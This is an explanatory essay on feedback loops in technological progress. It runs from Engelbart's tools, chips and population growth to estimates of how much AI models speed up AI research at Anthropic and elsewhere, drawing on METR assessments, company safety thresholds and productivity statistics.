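Engelbart's team did not achieve runaway growth in productivity. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that much would have changed if the team had traveled forward in time to see modern software. A good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a small team can't produce them all.

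Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had been bound to fail at this, and his reply on Overcoming Bias puts rough numbers on the reasons. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen beats retyping a page. But suppose he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of fighting the typewriter. The rest is thinking up good sentences and arguments, which the computer leaves to the writer, so an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. (Yudkowsky had met a science fiction author who went back to a typewriter because the word processor tempted him to revise too much.)

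A company also gets most of its technology from other people. If UberTool creates 1% of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Together, Yudkowsky's two corrections would shrink Engelbart's 20% to 0.02%. Yudkowsky also imagined a much better tool, with a 50% boost that leads to a further 10% and then 1%. This would make a team about 1.7 times as productive, but if the rest of the world had a thousand times as many people working on the same technology, it would still do about 600 times as much work as the team.

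One reader objected that Engelbart had succeeded, since the whole world now uses his kind of tools and nobody could design a modern chip without them. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had spread around the world, but said it had done so slowly and that its benefits had merged into ordinary economic growth. Hanson asked why anyone should expect an AI to do what UberTool could not. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might take over the intellectual work, which Engelbart's tools left to people.

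Engelbart's laboratory is only one case, and a team that loses its funding may fail for reasons unrelated to feedback. His ideas also spread to everyone, so a runaway loop set off by computers might have appeared in the whole economy rather than in his laboratory.

### Electricity and computers

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, American productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived. The growth rate then doubled for ten years, starting in 1915. Steam power had taken even longer to speed up growth, nearly 50 years.

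Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists call Solow's paradox. Part of the explanation is that computers were too small a share of American capital in 1987 to have added much to the country's growth (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*).

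The gains from information technology (IT) began around 1995. Byrne and colleagues measured them with growth accounting, which splits the growth of labour productivity (output per hour worked) into contributions from different sources. IT contributes when firms give their workers more computers, software and communication equipment, and when the industries that make these products become more efficient.

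| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From the use of IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From efficiency gains in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| All IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

Growth nearly doubled, and IT accounts directly for about half of the increase. That is a large effect for industries that never reached 7% of business output. Most of the other half came from efficiency gains in the rest of the economy. Some of those gains may also be due to computers, since firms reorganised around them, but growth accounting can't separate those gains from other improvements.

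Growth then returned to exactly its pre-boom rate. After nine years of faster growth, output per hour was about 14% higher than it would have been at the old rate, and IT's direct share of that was about 7%. So the computer boom looks like a level effect spread over a decade.

*Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald 2014) found that the slowdown began before the recession, in the industries that make IT or use it heavily, so the financial crisis of 2008 did not cause it. The technology kept improving at close to its old speed while its contribution to growth fell by more than half. Byrne and colleagues report that between 2003 and 2012 the chip industry still needed only 2.3 years to shrink the features on a chip by 30%, which roughly doubles the number of transistors in the same area.

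In 2013, Byrne and colleagues thought a second wave of productivity growth might follow as firms learned to use handheld devices and constant connections. It did not come in that decade. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year through the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026).

#### Could the statistics have missed it?

A firm that adopts a major new technology spends years training staff and redesigning its work. Accountants count these efforts as costs, although they are investments. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later it is too high, because the investments help produce output but nobody counts them as an input. Syverson, who developed this idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, calls the pattern the productivity J-curve. The early understatement can last well over a decade and add up to more than 10% of measured productivity.

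This is a good reason not to read much into a few slow years. But it affects when the gains appear more than how large they are in the long run, and it can't turn a boom that ended into one that kept speeding up.

Booms are also hard to recognise while they are happening. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. Data up to 1997 were not enough for the model to show with confidence that the computer boom had begun. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated chance of a new boom is about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. By Syverson's figures, labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He doubts that AI alone started the pickup, because investment in AI was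 still small at the time.

Syverson writes that past technologies of this importance raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. That makes an economy 10 to 35% more productive than it would have been. These technologies were among the most useful inventions in history, and each helped researchers as well as factories.

### A century and a half at 2%

Over longer periods, even these booms are hard to see. Jones (2026) puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, enough to make the average person about 20 times as rich. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows income per person since 1870 falling in the Great Depression, rebounding around the Second World War and otherwise staying close to a straight line.

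Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A factor of 100 million is almost 27 doublings, while fifty years of 2% annual growth is less than one and a half. Even if computers had caused all of that growth, each doubling of transistors would have made people only about 4% richer.

Electricity and computers may have kept growth from slowing, so the straight line does not prove that they did little. But the line is evidence that no feedback loop in the American economy was far above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate would then have kept rising.

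### Chips that help to design chips

Computer chips are the hardest case for the fax machine argument. They run the software that engineers use to design the next generation of chips. With a return to research of about 5, each doubling has to make chip researchers only 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, proposed a way to judge how much chips help engineers design new chips. He imagined engineers at Intel, then the leading chipmaker, working with computers ten years old, or with computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He guessed that neither would make much difference to the next doubling, which would take perhaps 19 months with the old computers or 17 with the future ones, instead of 18.

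That guess implies a very weak loop. If chips double in speed every 18 months, ten-year-old computers are about a hundred times slower. If using them slows research by only 5 or 6%, a 1% improvement in chips speeds up research by about 0.012%. Multiplying this by a return of 5 gives a loop strength of about 0.06.

Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and asked for corrections from anyone who had. A commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering there, responded that in his experience progress sped up roughly in proportion to computing power. He said engineers constantly simulated the physics of new chips, and with computers from ten years ahead they might get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known chipmakers depended so heavily on such simulations.

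But Jed was talking about design. To fit more transistors on a chip, a company also has to develop a new manufacturing process, and much of that work is physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. For his estimate, Jed assumed, "very conservatively", that extra computing power would not speed up process development at all. Under that assumption, Intel could have produced hundreds of times as many designs, or much stranger ones, without fitting more transistors on each chip.

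This may explain why both men could sound right. Taking computers away from chip designers would do enormous damage, just as cutting off half of a country's electricity would. Giving them much faster computers helps only until some other step holds up the work. So Yudkowsky's two questions probably have very different answers, and only the one about better computers matters to whether the loop can run away.

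Jed also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the harder designs had used up the extra computing power. The figures that Byrne and colleagues collected on chip generations are consistent with his account. A 30% shrink took three years on average from 1969 to 1993, 1.9 years over the next decade and 2.3 years after that. The cycle shortened once and then stayed at about two years, whereas in a strong loop it would have kept shortening.

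Another commenter asked how much of Moore's law came from adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues later found that the number of researchers had risen 18-fold, which suggests that most of it did, and better chips did not themselves increase the supply of engineers.

#### The loop through sales

Better chips brought in money to hire engineers. Shulman estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that the industry's revenue grew by a fifth of a doubling each time computing power doubled. At that rate, revenue would have doubled about four times, or grown 16-fold, over the 20 doublings of computing power in Bloom and colleagues' data. If companies spent a steady share of revenue on research, research would also have grown 16-fold, which is close to the actual increase.

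A response of 0.2 and a return of 5 give a loop strength of about 1, the boundary at which progress is steadily exponential, which describes Moore's law fairly well. The match is partly luck, since Shulman's fifth is a rough figure and wages also rose. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2008, that customers might respond so weakly to extra computing power that Intel spends just enough to deliver the next doubling.

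So the chip industry did have a strong loop, but it depended on hiring engineers from outside the industry. Because the industry started small, it could increase its staff 18-fold without taking too many workers from the rest of the economy. It could not do that many more times. Although the loop worked for 40 years, it was not self-sustaining, because it needed ever more people from elsewhere.

Shulman attributed the weak response of revenue both to the small number of tasks that computers could do and to how little computation they did compared with human brains. An H100, an Nvidia AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, does roughly as much computation as a human brain. Adding ten million of them a year to a world of eight billion people raises the total computation done by brains and chips by about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm, and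 nobody would expect doubling their number to double the economy.

The loop would be very different if the engineers ran on chips, as in Shulman's example of AI programs that replace them. Yudkowsky imagined an economy of simulated people whose thinking speeds up with every new generation of chips. With chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast, while human engineers given the same chips would still think at their usual speed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* defines its chip technology feedback loop similarly. Its central example is AI that does all the cognitive research at companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips.

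### The acceleration that did happen

Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses estimates of world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1, so the population doubled about every 1,850 years. Between AD 1 and 1900 it doubled about every 580 years. It then took 39 years to double from 3 billion in 1960 to 6 billion in 1999.

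Kremer explained this with the loop that Davidson also describes, in which more output feeds more people and more people have more ideas. For most of history, population grew until food was scarce again, so progress increased the population instead of making people richer. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

The loop condition shows how strong this could be. Suppose that 1% more land adds 0.25% to output and 1% more labour adds 0.75%. If technology improves by 1%, the population can grow by about 4% before income per person falls back to its starting level. Even with a return to research of only 0.32, the modern American figure, the loop strength is 4 × 0.32 = 1.28, above the threshold of 1. If 1% more land added a third of a percent to output instead, the strength would be 0.96. Nobody knows the true values for the ancient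 world, but the example shows that a loop can pass the threshold even where ideas are hard to find, provided that it also produces more people.

The loop also avoided the limits of a fax machine or a chip, because people can do every kind of work. Land was the main input that stayed fixed.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose after the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out. The theory predicts this order, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World, for instance, also had more animals that people could tame.

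#### Smooth curve or a few jumps?

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates smoothly. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period, the economy grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another such period could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. The storms he described in 2008 are a version of the same idea.

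David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the smooth curve and added random shocks. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the model projects that output will become infinite, with 2047 as the median date. The model also predicts faster growth than the world has had in recent decades. Roodman regarded the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out.

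There is no count of the world's population in 10,000 BC, and for most of the time since then, a figure for world output is little more than a guess at the population multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such guesses can't show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, the clearest being the Industrial Revolution.

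The dispute matters for forecasts. A smooth curve suggests that a single feedback loop was above the threshold for thousands of years and might resume if something restored it. If growth instead came in jumps, forecasters have only two or three events to learn from, and each may have had its own causes. Garfinkel's doubts about the shape of the curve seem justified. But growth has been so much faster in the last two centuries than in the previous ten thousand years that no plausible correction to the early numbers would remove the acceleration.

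#### Why the loop broke

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, people in one country after another began to have fewer children as they became richer. Economists give several reasons. More children survived, so parents needed fewer births to reach the family size they wanted. Schooling became more valuable, and parents spent more on each child. Women's wages rose, so taking time away from work to raise children cost them more income. Economists still disagree about how much each reason mattered.

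World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, although the world is far richer. A 1% improvement in technology once fed several percent more people. In rich countries it now raises incomes and adds few people or none, so the strength of Kremer's loop is close to zero whatever the return to research. Output per person has kept growing through the temporary gains that Jones describes, such as more schooling.

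## How large AI's help to AI research is, and how large it would have to be

Kremer's loop was strong because more output produced more people, who could do every kind of research. AI companies are trying to build machines that can do every kind of AI research. They and outside researchers have published enough figures to roughly estimate how strong the AI loop is, though many of the figures are uncertain.

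### What one point on the index must add

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the values in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × ε > 1. They measured AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the index. The calculation depends only on differences between scores.

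The return to research, r, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithms are twice as efficient if developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also each grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.

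The next factor is how much the score rises when algorithms improve. In Epoch AI's data, a model trained with about 2.7 (e) times as much computing power scores about 6.5 points higher, so one trained with twice as much scores about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the score by the same amount as doubling the computing power.

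Nobody has measured well the last factor, how much a better model adds to research, but the other factors determine how large it would have to be. With r = 1 and 6.5 points for each factor of e, the loop sustains itself if each point makes AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

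This 15% is for each point on Epoch AI's index, whereas the 15% for computer chips is how much more productive research must become each time the technology doubles. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth 4.5 points, and 15% for each point compounds to about 100%, as the loop condition requires when r is 1. The two figures match only because of how Epoch AI happened to scale its index.

### Why the estimate is 9%

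To estimate how much each point has added so far, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code by itself). Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

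Multiplying the factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%, not the required 100%. To meet the condition over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the loop strength was only 0.28. But the loop strength is an average over 16 points, so its recent value could be higher. They expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So their estimate doesn't show whether the loop will pass the threshold soon.

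The return to research is also less certain than a value of 1 suggests, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. If research effort triples every year, they imply the following:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Loop strength if a point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
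| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers all of model development, not just the first stage of training. If both it and the fourfold gain are right, the loop has already passed the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

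Another calculation in the same paper does not rely on staff surveys. If AI models are one part of the research workforce, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running them, times the percentage increase in model copies that one point is worth. Older data suggest that this increase is about 15 to 30%. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI models to reach the threshold, and at 15% the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to running models.

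### What the measurements measure

Published figures for how much AI helps range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. They cover different workers, tasks and dates, and most are opinions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

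In METR's 2026 follow-up, between 30 and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and probably some of the keenest AI users, so its estimate of AI's benefit is more likely too low than too high. Such trials will get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

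Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's judgement. In a May 2026 METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the self-reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times. The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. They compared what they produced using Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

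METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The trend in these reports may be more informative than their level. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported a median gain of 2 times, according to a thread quoted by wunan, a LessWrong user who doubted the figure. The median was 4 times in March. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that informal reports from Anthropic's staff had reached about 12 times by November 2026. A gain of 12 times would just meet the condition over 16 points, but the staff were using internal models that are probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which case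 the gain per point would still be below 15%.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The main reason, according to an earlier post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. The post's guess was that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive.

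Anthropic has also begun to measure how much work its models do almost alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company divided its model development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

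If AI did that 26% instantly, the staff could get about 35% more done. The actual gain could be larger, because this figure leaves out AI's help with the other 74%, or smaller, if staff spend much of the time they save checking the results. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months strongly suggests that AI's help is still growing, whereas the fax machine's help soon stopped growing.

#### Tests on single tasks

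Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task has a fixed goal and fixed scoring, though, and choosing goals is the part of research where Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people.

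Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments it had picked because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate AI judge, which could see how the work later turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because this selection favours the models, the results show that they are improving, but not that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

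More machine time doesn't always bring more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that many people had already worked on. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but had mostly stopped finding more by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People could keep making progress, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement.

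### From faster coding to faster progress

A gain in coding shrinks at several steps before it reaches the progress of AI.

Some of the extra code is worth less than the old code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, this work would not otherwise have been done, and the engineer in charge estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have spent four years on these fixes, they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

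The eightfold increase in code also means that engineers now write more code for each piece of research than they used to. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time, and every project needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, researchers could do at most twice as many projects, and so would produce at most twice as much code.

Coding is also only part of research. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula from the growth models, eight times as much code multiplies researchers' output by 2.8 if coding is half of their work, and by 1.5 if it is a fifth.

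Researchers then have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cotra assumes, as a simple case, that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of researchers' output. AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power, which faster research does not provide. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, making algorithmic progress 70% faster makes overall progress only 35% faster.

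| Compared with no AI help | Coding is half of research work | Coding is a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | 8 times | 8 times |
| Researchers' output | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

The same steps in reverse show how much help a given acceleration requires. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for AI progress as a whole to double. Squaring this shows that researchers' output would have to rise by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing to maintain the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it would be around ten times after several months. Researchers would then have to think, read and do everything else ten times as fast. A team of ten gets less done than one researcher working ten times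 as fast, because its members have to coordinate.

Anthropic's own estimate in spring 2026 was much higher. The company said that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, which implies a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making all of researchers' work about five times as fast would be enough.

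Much of the disagreement is about how much experiments hold research back. In Cotra's simple case, where researchers' work has an elasticity of 0.5, a fortyfold gain would make algorithms improve more than six times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.3, they would improve only three times as fast. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these values.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

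Researchers can also skip these steps and measure how fast the models improve. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

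The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

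The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The choice of starting date can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates from the spring. Growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but more than fourfold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

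An acceleration need not come from AI's help, either. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index almost doubled in April 2024, when AI could do little research. That speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step before they answer. Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the causes of the recent acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

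A loop below the threshold still multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1−R) as long as outside inputs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give an estimate of 0.56 for R, the loop's strength, which would eventually make AI progress about 2.3 times as fast. Even a true doubling therefore does not mean that the loop has passed the threshold, and METR's finding is consistent with that estimate.

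Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that each speed-up leads to another at least as large. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that is weaker than evidence that speed-ups will sustain themselves in this way.

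#### The speed-ups that companies treat as a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. Cotra explains that under the version in force since July 2026, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement included making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

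Anthropic is close to its threshold or past it. In August 2026 its public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

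A factor of two makes sense as a warning level, because it is large enough to notice and leaves some time to respond.

### The return to research in AI software

If machines did all AI research, the loop would sustain itself at any r above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the number of people who publish in the field. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Tadepalli lists these beside an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and the computer chess estimate of Erdil and colleagues:

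| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend below it. The estimates measure research by counting authors, which is crude, and they could be too high or too low if people in neighbouring fields contributed without being counted. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise r.

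Another problem is that most of these estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of artificial researchers depends more directly on how cheaply a company can run one. Tadepalli therefore estimated the return from running costs, and added the condition that AI must become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people slow down the research as a whole. New abilities alone are not enough, since they only spread a fixed stock of computers over more tasks.

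Tadepalli estimated the second return from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work that still needs humans. This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so progress in making AI cheaper to run looks more likely to be the limit than progress in giving it new abilities.

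Both returns exceeded one in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The speed at which models become more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if machines did all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress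 at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues' result of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of stepping on each other's toes. With the same r but λ = 1, the speed-up takes about 23 months, and with λ = 0.5 it takes 44. If software quality only tripled each year at the start, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the 17 months would become 29. With r = 1.1 and λ = 1, the speed-up would take five and a half years, and with r below one it would never happen.

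The calculation is also cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, while full automation would add a large workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. The computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million.

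### Computing power for experiments

Whether so many researchers could make much progress depends on how many experiments they could run, because even a researcher who thinks ten times as fast has to wait for the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of the models it released. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

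In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether AI companies can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour. Their estimates range from not at all to fairly easily. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software improvements alone could not set off an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, which encourages companies to make both larger.

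Researchers disagree about whether experiments have to grow. Some methods work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little, so a small test could have missed most of its value. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better predictions would let them do more with the same computers.

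This question also affects the estimates of r. They come from years when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power both grew, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to computing power. Suppose the two contributed equally and grew equally fast. If computing power were then held fixed, Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for the loop to sustain itself even if machines did all the research. But if better software lets the same computers run proportionally more useful experiments, effective computing power grows with the software, and the original range applies.

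AI companies could settle this by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply, by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

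## Why faster AI research need not speed up the whole economy

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, but AI's effect on productivity across the American economy is still hard to find in official statistics.

### AI in the productivity statistics

AI can help a great deal with particular jobs. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) lists studies in which it made customer support workers 15% more productive and programmers about 56% faster. Estimates for the whole economy are far lower. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the gain from generative AI at 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, or about half a percent a year.

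The bank's economists have since searched 490,000 transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. By the end of 2025, about 15% of what executives said about productivity concerned AI, but about 95% of those sentences described gains they expected rather than gains they already had. Few claimed current gains, even though executives have good reason to sound hopeful on these calls.

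Ivan Yotzov and colleagues got a similar result from a survey of more than 5,000 executives, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three, which implies that firms would use slightly less labour. The Atlanta Fed surveyed about 750 executives and did find gains. But the executives perceived larger gains than the bank could measure from figures such as revenue, according to Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*.

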